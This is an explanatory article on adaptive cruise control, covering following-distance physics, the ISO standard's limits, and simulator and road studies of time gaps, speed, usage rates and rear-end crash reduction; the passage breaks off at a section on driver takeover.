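# Adaptive cruise control, following distance and rear-end crashes: what it improves and where the benefit is lost

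## What does adaptive cruise control do, and what is a safe following distance?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver chooses the speed and the gap, and still steers and watches the road while the system works the accelerator and brakes. Mitsubishi began selling an early version in Japan in 1995 that could ease off the throttle and change down a gear but could not brake. Today's systems can brake, and many follow the traffic ahead down to a standstill.

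The safety case for ACC mainly concerns rear-end crashes, in which a car hits the lead vehicle (the one directly ahead in the same lane). These make up roughly a quarter to a third of the crashes that US police record in a typical year, but a much smaller share of the fatal ones.

### How a rear-end crash comes about

Whether the following car stops in time depends on the gap, the closing speed, the delay before its driver brakes, and how hard each vehicle brakes. Drivers and engineers usually express the gap in seconds, as the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the following car's speed. A car travelling 45 m behind another at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) therefore has a time gap of 1.5 seconds. Many studies instead report "time headway", which strictly also includes one vehicle length. For an ordinary car at 30 m/s, that adds about 0.15 seconds, which matters when two studies differ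 by only a tenth or two of a second.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one behind the other, and the lead car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*, a track study of partly automated cars, used that figure for maximum braking. It is a deliberately cautious allowance for tyre grip, since real cars can brake harder. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice and reach the pedal, then brakes equally hard. When the follower starts braking, the lead car is already 9 m/s slower. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the follower stays 9 m/s faster until the lead car stops, and the gap shrinks throughout.

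| Time gap | Distance at 30 m/s | Outcome in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 30 m | Collision after about 4 seconds, at a closing speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | The cars stop bumper to bumper |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | The follower stops with 15 m to spare |

The general condition for avoiding the crash, when the follower brakes no harder than the lead vehicle, is

time gap ≥ reaction time + (v / 2) × (1 / b_follower − 1 / b_lead)

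where v is the shared starting speed and the two b's are the decelerations. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the second part vanishes and the time gap only has to match the reaction time, whatever the speed. That is the attraction of a rule in seconds.

The two-second rule taught to learner drivers is best explained as reaction time plus a margin. It is unclear who first settled on two seconds, but reacting takes 1 to 1.5 seconds, and the rest allows for a driver who is distracted or brakes less firmly than the car in front. German advice is similar. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives the motoring club ADAC's figure as 1.8 seconds, which matches the German rule of thumb "half the speedometer" (50 m at 100 km/h). Drivers tend to follow more closely than this. The same review puts the usual human time gap at 1 to 2 seconds, while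 *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre, 2019) gives a wider range of 1 to 3 seconds.

A second measure, time to collision, is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, calculated by dividing the distance to the lead vehicle by the closing speed. It shows how far a situation has already deteriorated, whereas time gap shows how much room there is if something goes wrong. The two measures can disagree completely. A car 5 m behind a lorry and travelling at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision but a dangerously short time gap. A car 45 m behind a vehicle that is 10 m/s slower can have a reasonable time gap of 1.5 seconds but a time to collision of 4.5 seconds.

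### One control cycle

ACC repeats the same short routine many times a second. A radar, a camera, a laser scanner or some combination of them measures the distance to the lead vehicle and the difference in speed. The controller then works out what the distance ought to be. In the form that Jiang (2019), in *Modeling and Simulation of Adaptive Cruise Control System*, uses, the target is

target distance = d₀ + T × v

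Here d₀ is the standstill distance (the few metres that should remain when both vehicles have stopped), T is the time gap the driver has selected, and v is the car's own speed. With d₀ at 3 m and T at 1.5 seconds, the target is 48 m at 30 m/s and 18 m at 10 m/s. Engineers call this a constant time-gap policy. Keeping a fixed distance at all speeds fell out of consideration in the mid-1990s, when, according to Korbmacher and colleagues, researchers showed that it cannot keep a line of cars stable.

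Next the controller turns the mismatch into an acceleration. Lee and Lee (2025), in *String Stability Analysis and Design Guidelines for PD Controllers*, use about the simplest law that works. With the standstill distance added, it reads

a = k₁ × (d − d₀ − T × v) + k₂ × (v_lead − v)

The first bracket is the distance error, the measured distance d minus the target. It is negative when the car is too close, which acts to slow the car. The second is the speed difference, which is negative when the lead vehicle is slower. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to each. With only the first term, the controller would not respond to a braking lead vehicle until the gap had begun to shrink; the second term makes it respond sooner. When the distance is on target and the speeds match, both brackets are zero and the car keeps its speed.

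Manufacturers do not publish their controllers, so the gains used here, 0.1 for k₁ and 0.6 for k₂, are invented but plausible. A car at 30 m/s that is 5 m too close to a lead vehicle doing 28 m/s gets 0.1 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.7 m/s², which is mild braking. If the same car comes up behind a lorry doing 20 m/s with the gap exactly on target, the law gives −6 m/s². ACC will not brake that hard, so it reduces the demand to its braking limit, the strongest deceleration it will apply by itself. A lower-level controller converts the result into throttle or brake commands. When there is no lead vehicle, or only a faster one, the system holds the set speed.

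The braking limit does no harm behind the lorry, because losing 10 m/s at 3.5 m/s² uses up only about 14 m of the 48 m available. If the lead vehicle instead brakes from 30 m/s to a halt at 6 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop. A follower limited to 3.5 m/s² needs 129 m, plus another 30 m if the system takes one second to respond. The starting gap would have to be about 84 m, or 2.8 seconds, which is more than drivers usually keep and more than the two-second rule recommends. The driver or another system therefore has to provide the extra braking when the lead vehicle brakes hard at motorway speed. Researchers call it a late manual intervention when the driver does this too late to avoid the crash.

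One second is a reasonable guess for the response delay, but estimates vary. Tordeux and colleagues cite 0.5 to 1 second. Korbmacher and colleagues report a test at the AstaZero track in Sweden in which five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, no quicker than an attentive human. They attribute the slow response to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride.

Delay matters most in a line of ACC cars. Tordeux and colleagues show that, under the constant time-gap law, a small dip in speed fades from car to car only if the time gap is more than twice the delay. Otherwise each car slows a little more than the one ahead. A delay of one second would therefore require a time gap above two seconds. With the AstaZero figures, the gap would have to be well over three seconds, although a response time measured on the road is not quite the same as the delay in the formula.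 In road tests by Gunter's group, reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, all seven ACC cars amplified disturbances at every setting. In a line of eight vehicles, a 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 19 mph at the back, and the last car dropped below the speed at which its ACC could operate. A driver near the back of such a line may therefore face sharper braking than occurred at the front.

### What the international standard requires

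The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets minimum requirements for adaptive cruise control in standard 15622. The third edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), was still current in mid-2026, although ISO had marked it for revision. A draft of the fourth edition is dated May 2026, and the German standards institute's notice, DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), listed 4 August as the deadline for comments.

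Under the 2018 standard, the shortest time gap a driver can select must be at least 0.8 seconds, and above 8 m/s (29 km/h) the car must offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. Research papers often condense this into a permitted range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, which obscures the fact that the standard guarantees drivers the option of a reasonable gap but doesn't make them choose it. A car that follows at 0.8 seconds, which is 24 m at 30 m/s, complies. The actual distance may also fall below the minimum for a while, for instance when another car cuts in, provided the system then restores it.

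The standard limits how hard the system may brake. Tordeux and colleagues give the maximum deceleration as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) also reports the 3.5 m/s² figure, along with a limit of 2.5 m/s³ on how quickly braking may build up. According to *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), the build-up limit is 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s and rises to 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s. At 2.5 m/s³, the system needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 3.5 m/s², and a car that starts at 30 m/s covers about 41 m in that time.

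Manufacturers can set a braking limit below the maximum allowed. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) examined Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, along with data from commercial systems, and found that they restrict braking, especially at high speed. In one modelled emergency, a car with a higher braking limit stopped safely, but with a lower limit the driver had to take over at 10 m/s, when the spacing was already unsafe. Buyers can look up the limit because ISO requires the owner's manual to state the system's deceleration capability clearly.

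The standard gives the goal of ACC as partly automating speed control and relieving the driver "in a convenient manner". ACC is mainly for motorways in free-flowing traffic, which by definition excludes emergency braking, though systems that work down to standstill are also meant for congestion. The standard does not require ACC to respond to stationary or very slow objects, which is one of several situations that ACC can miss. It therefore specifies a comfort feature, and any safety benefit is a by-product that should be looked for in data rather than assumed from the design.

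### How it differs from neighbouring systems

Car makers sell ACC under many brand names and usually in a package with other functions, so drivers and even researchers confuse them.

| System | When it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | When the driver switches it on | Holds the set speed, whatever is ahead |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | When the driver switches it on | Holds the set speed and slows to keep the gap, up to its braking limit |
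| Forward collision warning (FCW) | Normally always | Alerts the driver that a crash is likely; does not brake |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Normally always | Brakes hard when a crash is imminent |
| Partial driving automation | When the driver switches it on | Combines ACC with continuous steering support, under the driver's constant supervision |

The most important systems to distinguish are adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which both apply the brakes and may share a radar and a camera. ACC acts early and gently throughout a journey to prevent a dangerous situation from forming, whereas AEB stays idle for months and then brakes hard just before an impact. If ACC prevents crashes that AEB would not, it presumably does so by keeping a longer gap.

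With ACC on, the driver still has to steer, watch the road, choose a sensible speed and gap, and brake when the system can't handle the situation. Partial driving automation also does much of the steering, but the driver remains fully responsible. The driver must therefore watch for the rare moments when the system falls short, which people do badly when they have little else to do. Drivers who don't have to work the pedals may also look away more often or choose a higher speed. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, meaning a change in driving that a safety or comfort system causes but its designers did not intend.

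### How many cars have it

Most vehicle models on the market now offer ACC, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. The share of new cars sold with it is lower, because some models offer it only as an extra or on more expensive versions. The share of all cars on the road with ACC is lower still, because cars last well over a decade.

A car is equipped if it has ACC, and ACC is engaged when it is switched on. Most crash data record only whether a car is equipped. Studies can use these data to calculate a rate ratio, which is the crash rate of equipped cars divided by that of other cars. A ratio of 0.90 means that equipped cars have 10% fewer crashes per mile. This figure combines miles driven with ACC on and miles driven with it off, so even a large effect while ACC is engaged would look small if drivers seldom switched it on.

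## Do drivers follow at a safer distance when it is on?

In most road studies, drivers kept a somewhat longer average time gap with ACC on than when driving manually, and they spent far less time within a second of the vehicle ahead. The evidence on speed is more mixed, and in one well-known simulator experiment, drivers using ACC both drove faster and left shorter gaps.

Time spent at very short gaps matters more for crash risk than the average gap does. A driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react and keeps a constant gap of 1.5 seconds can always stop in time if both cars brake equally hard. If the same driver spends half the journey at 0.6 seconds and half at 2.4 seconds, the average is still 1.5 seconds, but during the 0.6-second half, a hard stop by the car ahead would cause a crash.

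ACC holds the gap the driver has selected, which tends to prevent most tailgating as well as the long gaps people leave when they are in no hurry. The average gap can therefore rise, fall or stay the same while drivers spend less time dangerously close to the car ahead. Researchers usually count a gap as too short when it is under one second, but that cutoff is a convention and not a safe limit, since many drivers take longer than that to react.

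### Simulator studies disagree

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2014), in *Driver's behavioral adaptation to Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, compared two matched groups in a driving simulator: people who already used ACC and people who did not. Everyone drove with and without the system. Drivers kept safer time gaps with ACC on, and the gaps improved more among the experienced users. They also drove slightly slower with it on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

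The researchers concluded that ACC caused no harmful changes in drivers' speed or gap and that it had the potential to improve safety. This is a weaker claim than saying that ACC lowers the risk of unsafe gaps. They added that the size of the benefit seemed to depend heavily on the speed of the surrounding traffic and on the shortest gap the system offers, both of which the experimenters set in a simulator.

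An earlier simulator study, *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)* (Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, 1998), found nearly the opposite. Its participants drove faster, had smaller minimum gaps and braked harder with ACC. *Behavioural effects of Advanced Cruise Control Use* (Dragutinovic, Brookhuis and colleagues, 2005) gives figures for what is evidently the same experiment. With ACC, the 38 drivers averaged 8 km/h more, and their average time gap was 1.1 to 3 seconds shorter, depending on the group.

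Dragutinovic and colleagues based those gap figures on the condition in which the experimenters had fixed ACC at 1.5 seconds, so the drivers must have averaged between 2.6 and 4.5 seconds on their own. ACC shortened their gaps because the experimenters had set it to, and 1.5 seconds is hardly tailgating. Dragutinovic and colleagues point out that experimenters had fixed most of the ACC gaps in the studies they analysed.

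The experiment is still somewhat concerning because the participants chose the higher speed themselves. Hoedemaeker's later overview, *Driving with intelligent vehicles* (2000), reported that they also spent more time in the left lane and swayed more. Minimum gaps shrank much more among self-described slow drivers than among fast ones, as expected if ACC pulls everyone towards the same gap. Hoedemaeker also found that drivers accepted ACC settings of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds very well, so their comfort is a poor guide to whether a gap is safe.

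Across nine simulator experiments, Dragutinovic and colleagues found almost no average effect on speed (a rise of 0.1 km/h). But the results fell into two clusters, one with an average rise of 2.5 km/h and the other with an average fall of 2.3 km/h. Speed rose most clearly with systems that took over more of the driving, for instance by stopping the car completely, and drivers also tended to follow more closely in those experiments. Dragutinovic and colleagues suggested that the more a system does, the more drivers adapt to it.

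This is weak evidence for a general rule, because without Hoedemaeker's experiment the average rise in the first cluster drops from 2.5 to about 0.7 km/h. The idea is still worth testing, since a modern ACC that works down to standstill is more like Hoedemaeker's system than like the first ones on the market.

### Road studies mostly find longer gaps

General Motors led the main US field test of ACC under an agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005) reports that 96 drivers from southeastern Michigan used a specially equipped Buick LeSabre as their own car for three or four weeks. *Overview and Evaluation of the Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (Ference and Najm, 2005) adds that the drivers came from three age bands between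 20 and 70. They had only ordinary cruise control in the first week, and after that they also had ACC and forward collision warning (FCW).

On freeways, adaptive cruise control cut the share of time drivers spent less than one second behind the vehicle ahead by about 60% in sparse traffic and 70% in heavy traffic, compared with manual driving. Forward collision warning reduced it much less, from 30% of their time to 26%.

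Most of the ACC result follows from the system's design. Its shortest setting was 1.0 seconds, so it would not follow more closely than that unless another car cut in or the driver overrode it. About half the participants did press the accelerator at some point to get much closer than the selected gap, several of them apparently to make the driver ahead leave the fast lane. The 60–70% figure does not apply to every car on sale, because ISO allows a minimum setting of 0.8 seconds. Even when ACC works as intended, a driver who picks that setting will spend most of the time less than one second behind the car ahead.

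It is less clear that the longer gaps prevented dangerous situations. In sparse freeway traffic, drivers using ACC were much less likely than manual drivers to have a conflict while closing on a slower vehicle. In dense traffic, the distribution of conflicts was nearly the same with and without ACC.

The most useful figures on average gaps come from *Driving characteristics and adaptive cruise control* (Schakel, Gorter and colleagues, 2017), a study of eight drivers recorded on freeways for four to five weeks. They drove their own cars, so they were already used to the system. In free-flowing traffic, the average time gap rose from 0.99 seconds with ACC off to 1.15 seconds with it on, and it rose for every driver. In saturated traffic, defined as traffic moving at 60 to 100 km/h, the average rose from 0.98 to 1.20 seconds, though individual results ranged from a 6% fall to a 42% rise. Gaps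 also varied less with ACC on.

Even the longer averages are well short of the two-second rule, partly because the researchers could only grade distances up to 50 m and left out anything longer. At 120 km/h, 50 m is 1.5 seconds. The true averages must be higher both with and without ACC, and the difference between them could be larger or smaller than reported.

Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022), in *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, studied newer cars, in which ACC worked down to standstill and came with steering support. Ten men aged 39 to 55 drove a BMW 5 Series or a Tesla in the Netherlands, manually for a month and then with the systems available for two months. The researchers divided steady stretches of motorway driving behind a lead vehicle into 10-second intervals. They counted how often a gap above one second in one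 interval fell below one second in the next, and did the same for speeding.

| System state | Gap fell below 1 second | Driver began speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 264 of 1,313 (20%) | 130 of 2,082 (6%) |
| Steering support only | 36 of 176 (20%) | 12 of 327 (4%) |
| ACC and steering support | 62 of 2,184 (3%) | 55 of 2,036 (3%) |
| ACC and steering support, driver pressing the accelerator | 6 of 18 (33%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

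Steering support alone made no difference to short gaps, so the improvement presumably came from ACC. After allowing for speed, acceleration, the current gap and other conditions, the model of Varotto and colleagues implies that ACC cut the odds of a short gap by about 93% in one brand and 57% in the other. They kept the brands anonymous. Only three Tesla drivers and seven BMW drivers took part, which is too few to put much weight on the exact figures.

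The table counts how often a short gap began, not how long drivers spent at one. A rough estimate from other counts in the paper suggests that, when following another vehicle, the men were less than one second behind it for about half the time when driving manually and about a twentieth of the time with ACC on. These counts come from slightly different subsets of the data, so only the large difference between the two estimates is reliable.

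Varotto and colleagues also found 13 cases of hard braking (above 4 m/s²) and 7 cases where the time to collision fell below 3 seconds, too few to tell whether ACC made either less common.

The European field test euroFOT was far larger, with more than 900 cars and trucks at five sites in Sweden, Germany, Italy and France, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *European Large-Scale Field Operational Tests on In-Vehicle Systems* (2014). A companion summary by the department (2014) describes a three-month baseline followed by nine months with the systems. According to Varotto and colleagues, the project's safety results showed a longer average gap, a smaller proportion of short gaps and less frequent harsh braking, with no effect on average speed.

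The euroFOT researchers evaluated ACC and FCW together as a single function, so some of the improvement may be due to the warning. The warning probably contributed less than ACC, because ACC did much more than FCW to reduce short gaps in the US field test.

Not every road study found a longer gap with ACC. Varotto and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Morando's group in which the median time gap on motorways and rural roads was shorter with ACC than in manual driving. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Várhelyi's group in which people drove a set route in a prototype with automated steering and speed control. The average distance did not change significantly with the system on, but an observer in the car recorded gaps under a second only one-seventh as often.

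Várhelyi's result shows how an average can hide the improvement. However, the observer also recorded conflicts with other vehicles and sudden braking more often with the system on. This may not apply to the systems people buy, because the study had complete data for only twelve drivers and used a prototype instead of a production car. Still, a drop in short gaps is not enough to show that dangerous moments also became less frequent.

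*How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models* (Aldugom, Izen and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulator and road research and concludes that most of it shows longer time gaps with ACC.

### Why the gain varies

The effect on following distance depends largely on how a driver follows without the system. Hoedemaeker noted in *Effecten van verschillende volgtijden van Intelligente Cruise Control ICC systemen op rijgedrag* that each driver keeps a fairly constant time gap, but that the preferred gap varies widely between drivers. A driver who normally follows at 0.7 seconds gains at least 0.3 seconds from a system whose shortest setting is 1.0, which removes a serious risk. If the longest setting is 2.0 seconds, a driver who normally leaves 2.5 loses at least half a second of a comfortable margin.

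Owners' accounts suggest that ACC leads some drivers to leave a larger gap and others a smaller one. In *Use of Advanced In-Vehicle Technology By Young and Older Early Adopters*, Jenness, Lerner and colleagues (2008) surveyed customers of a Californian motoring club's insurance arm, 370 of whom had ACC. Half said they would keep the same gap without it, 26% said they would keep a smaller one and 23% a larger one. Yet only 8% agreed that they tended to follow more closely when using ACC, which is hard to reconcile with the 23%. Because of this inconsistency, and because only about 17% of the questionnaires were returned, measured gaps are much better evidence.

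Following distance also depends on the setting the driver picks. In the US field test, drivers could choose from six settings between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds. They drove about a quarter of their ACC mileage at the shortest setting, which younger drivers favoured, and another quarter at the longest, which older drivers favoured. In the survey by Jenness and colleagues, 11% of owners said they usually used the shortest setting and 24% the longest. Part of the difference may arise because the survey figures are shares of owners, while the field test figures are shares of miles driven.

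Drivers rarely change the setting once they have chosen it. The typical participant in the US test changed it two or three times in three weeks. Participants tended to use shorter gaps on freeways than on surface streets, and longer ones with the wipers on. They also chose shorter gaps in the dark, which the researchers found hard to explain. The setting a car starts with could therefore have a lasting effect on how closely it follows, though none of these studies tested that.

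A driver who sets a sensible gap of 1.5 or 2 seconds leaves room for another car to cut in. In the US test, this happened more often ahead of cars on ACC than ahead of cars driven manually, especially in dense traffic. Each cut-in shortens the gap until ACC restores it. In the data from Varotto and colleagues, which include manual driving, the gap fell below one second after 28% of the intervals in which the lead vehicle changed, compared with 9% of the others. Cut-ins may be why 18% of the owners in the survey set a shorter gap in heavy traffic, even though that is when they are most likely to need a longer one.

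Schakel and colleagues found perhaps the most important qualification when they sorted their data from saturated and congested traffic by how hard the car was accelerating or braking. At a steady speed, gaps were longer with ACC on, but when the car was slowing by more than 0.5 m/s², the time gap was shorter with ACC.

Schakel and colleagues attribute the shorter time gap with ACC to a lack of anticipation. A person can ease off early and let the gap open before the extra room is needed, whereas ACC brakes partly in response to a gap that is already shrinking. The distance in metres was larger with ACC, but the speed was also higher, by enough to make the time gap shorter. ACC therefore provides extra room mainly in steady following, and some or all of that room may be gone by the time traffic is slowing down.

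### Do drivers only use it when following is easy?

Drivers decide when to switch ACC on. If they mainly use it in light, steady traffic, where they would have left plenty of room anyway, comparing it with their manual driving will make the system look better than it is.

The US field test gives some evidence that drivers did not use ACC only on empty roads. Participants used it for 60% of the distance they drove on interstate highways, and in dense traffic they used it at 3.5 times the rate of ordinary cruise control. When the researchers compared ACC with manual driving at the same level of freeway traffic, they found a larger reduction in short gaps in heavy traffic than in lighter traffic. Schakel and colleagues also compared the two in similar traffic, which they grouped by speed. They told half their participants to leave ACC off for the final two weeks, because those drivers used it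 so much that there would otherwise have been too little manual driving to compare.

The data from Varotto and colleagues allow a more direct check, because their participants first drove for a month without the systems. In that month, a gap above one second was followed by a gap below one second in 21% of intervals, compared with 6.5% in the two months with the systems. The second figure covers all the men's driving in those two months, whether or not ACC was on.

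Drivers' choice of when to use ACC is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. If they had used it on easy stretches and driven the hard ones themselves, their manual driving should have looked worse than before. Assuming that the men kept to their instructions in the first month, the published counts put their manual driving in the later months at about 18%, slightly better than the 21% they started with.

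Varotto and colleagues analysed only steady daytime driving on motorways with speed limits of 100 km/h or more, and they excluded lane changes and changes of setting. The month without the systems always came first, so the season or growing familiarity with the car could partly explain the results. Participants in all these road studies also knew that researchers were recording them.

### Could higher speed cancel the gain?

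Driving faster with ACC could offset the safety benefit of a longer time gap. In the US field test, 80 mph, the highest speed the system allowed, was among the three speeds drivers set most often with ACC. They had chosen it only a tenth as often with ordinary cruise control. They did not necessarily drive that fast, because they often set a speed above that of the traffic and let ACC follow the vehicle ahead. The risk is that when that vehicle turns off or changes lane, the car speeds up towards a set speed the driver may not have intended to reach.

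Studies differ on whether drivers speed more with ACC on. In the intervals that Varotto and colleagues examined, drivers began speeding about half as often with ACC on as in manual driving, except when they overrode the system with the accelerator. The longer ACC had been on, the more likely they were to speed. But Aldugom and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Monfort and others at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers. Drivers in that study were above the speed limit 95% of the time with ACC on and 77% of the time when driving manually.

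Both findings can be true. Varotto and colleagues counted speeding only behind a lead vehicle, where ACC matches the speed of the traffic. Monfort's group looked at free-flowing traffic, where the car holds whatever speed the driver has set. Varotto and colleagues also ignored speeds too slightly over the limit to bring a Dutch fine, whereas Monfort's group measured the share of time above the limit, which does not show how far above it drivers went.

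While a car is following another, extra speed does little to cancel the benefit of a longer time gap, because the follower can't stay faster than the lead car for long without closing the gap. If the whole line of traffic moved faster, the necessary time gap would grow only where the follower brakes less hard than the lead car. If the follower brakes at 5 m/s² and the lead car at 6 m/s², then by the formula given earlier, an extra 8 km/h raises the necessary gap by about 0.04 seconds. That is a small part of the 0.16 to 0.22 seconds that Schakel's drivers gained. But if the driver leaves all the braking to a system limited to 3.5 m/s², the increase is about 0.13 seconds, which would cancel most of the gain.

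The ACC gap setting does not help when a driver with no car ahead comes upon a stationary queue, because until then there was no gap to keep. Suppose the driver is travelling at 108 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at 6 m/s² and stops just short of the last car. At 116 km/h, the same driver, seeing the queue from the same distance, would hit it at about 48 km/h.

If drivers go faster with adaptive cruise control on, the added crash risk could cancel the overall benefit of longer gaps. Dragutinovic and colleagues cite 1994 research in which a 1 km/h rise in speed went with 3% more crashes, though they caution that the relationship varies with road type and starting speed. Ference and Najm report that rear-end crashes made up 28% of police-reported crashes in the US in 2003. On these figures, each extra 1 km/h would cancel a cut of about 11% in rear-end crashes. The 8 km/h rise in Hoedemaeker's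 simulator would outweigh almost any benefit from longer gaps, while a rise of 1 or 2 km/h would cancel only a modest one.

None of the road studies described here found a rise in average speed close to 8 km/h, and euroFOT found no change. The IIHS result is a reason not to dismiss the problem of higher speeds, particularly on open roads. But for drivers who would otherwise tailgate in busy traffic, going a few kilometres per hour faster on emptier stretches seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit of eliminating most of the time they spend less than a second behind the car ahead.

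## How often is it on, and what happens to the gap when it is switched off?

ACC can keep a longer gap only while it is engaged. In recent US studies of production cars, drivers used ACC, or a system built on it, for roughly 20% to 40% of their motorway miles. The distance to the vehicle ahead usually shrinks in the first seconds after drivers switch the system off, largely because they tend to do so when they are already closing in.

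### How much drivers use it

Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, had volunteers drive one of two cars for four weeks. The Range Rover Evoque had ACC alone. The Volvo S90 had ACC and also Pilot Assist, a form of partial driving automation. A software update improved the steering support partway through the study. A summary, IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), gives these shares of the miles driven on interstates and other freeways:

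| Car | ACC alone | Pilot Assist | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evoque | 40% | not fitted | 40% |
| S90 before the update | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| S90 after the update | 8% | 20% | 28% |

The last column matters most for following distance, because Pilot Assist also controls the gap. The two cars had different drivers, so the Evoque's higher figure may be due more to the drivers than to the system.

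Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites the same research but puts average use of Pilot Assist at 8% to 20%, depending on the software. The lower figure should probably be 11%, since IIHS gives 8% for ACC alone, and Reagan and colleagues say Pilot Assist use doubled. Cicchino adds that individual drivers used Pilot Assist for anything from 0.2% to 65% of their miles on limited-access roads (motorways and similar roads without junctions). The average is therefore a poor guide to how much any one driver uses it.

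The largest body of data concerns Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free partial driving automation. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, analysed data that 2,642 Cadillacs transmitted over 14 months from February 2020. Drivers had Super Cruise engaged for 18% of their motorway distance, and for 45% of the motorway distance where all the conditions for using it were met, such as visible lane markings. These Cadillacs also offered ACC without automated steering, so the car must have been controlling the gap for more than 18% of the motorway distance.

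In 28% of the vehicles, nobody ever engaged Super Cruise. Among the rest, nearly half had it on for at most 10% of their motorway distance, and 14% had it on for more than half. Cicchino gives an average of 40% among vehicles that used it. That figure must use a narrower definition of eligible driving, because the published distribution limits the average to about 31% of motorway distance.

Drivers also used Super Cruise in short bursts. Half the engagements lasted less than 2.6 minutes, and the typical break before the next one on the same trip was 49 seconds.

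Newer figures show how many people use Super Cruise but not for what share of their miles. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, covered 5,829 vehicles from the 2021 model year, and drivers again used Super Cruise at least once in 72% of them. In April 2026, GM reported that over half of Super Cruise drivers used it weekly and nearly 85% monthly, but a weekly user could be someone who turns it on for only five minutes a week.

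Drivers use ACC alone most in free-flowing traffic, where they are least likely to need help keeping a gap. *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation* (LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared ACC alone with manual driving on motorways. The odds that ACC was on were 4.4 times as high in free-flowing traffic, defined as never falling more than 5 mph below the speed limit. The odds were twice as high outside cities, and somewhat higher at night, in dry weather and on straighter roads.

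### The most that ACC could prevent

Interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. Cicchino calculates that 6% of all police-reported crashes happened on interstates and were of the two types that partial driving automation might prevent, which are rear-end crashes and crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane. If drivers used the system for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all police-reported crashes.

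ACC does nothing about lane drift, so its own ceiling must be lower, but Cicchino does not split the 6%. AEB, together with forward collision warning, already prevents about half of rear-end crashes. The remaining ceiling is therefore

relevant rear-end crashes × share of miles with ACC engaged × share that AEB does not prevent

The table applies this to different levels of use. The middle column generously assumes that all of the 6% are rear-end crashes, and the last assumes that half are.

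| Share of interstate miles with the system engaged | Ceiling if all 6% are rear-end crashes | Ceiling if half are |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (Super Cruise) | 0.5% of all crashes | 0.3% |
| 28% (Volvo after the update) | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% (Evoque) | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% (Cicchino's example) | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Reaching even these figures would require every car to have ACC, and ACC to prevent every rear-end crash that AEB does not.

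The calculation also assumes that crashes are spread evenly over the miles driven with and without ACC, which is unlikely because drivers use ACC much more in free-flowing traffic. Suppose drivers use ACC for 40% of motorway miles, half of all motorway miles are free-flowing, and three quarters of rear-end crashes happen in the other half. With the 4.4-fold difference in odds, ACC would be on for about 57% of the free-flowing miles and 23% of the rest. The miles driven with ACC would then account for about 32% of the crashes, rather than 40%. The traffic and crash splits are invented, but any realistic figures would also lower the share.

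But the calculation covers only interstates, and most rear-end crashes happen elsewhere. Rear-end crashes make up at least a quarter of all police-reported crashes, and interstates can account for no more than 6 percentage points of that, so rear-end crashes on other roads make up roughly a fifth of all crashes. IIHS reports that the Evoque drivers had ACC on for 7% of their miles on major roads other than freeways. If that rate applied to all non-interstate roads, the ceiling there would be about 0.7% of all crashes after subtracting AEB's share, similar to the interstate figures.

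The real potential on those roads is probably much smaller. Drivers are likely to use adaptive cruise control less on minor streets, and many rear-end crashes there involve vehicles stopped at junctions. IIHS notes that these systems don't react to traffic lights and can have trouble detecting stopped vehicles.

Low use also makes a real benefit hard to detect in crash data. If ACC prevented 30% of rear-end crashes while engaged, and drivers used it for 40% of their motorway miles, equipped cars would have a rate ratio of about 0.88 on motorways. At 20% use the ratio would be 0.94, and a study would need a very large number of crashes to distinguish that from no effect.

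### Why drivers take over

A driver can deactivate ACC by pressing the brake or the off button, and it then stays off until the driver switches it on again. The driver can also override it temporarily by pressing the accelerator, and ACC resumes control when the driver releases the pedal.

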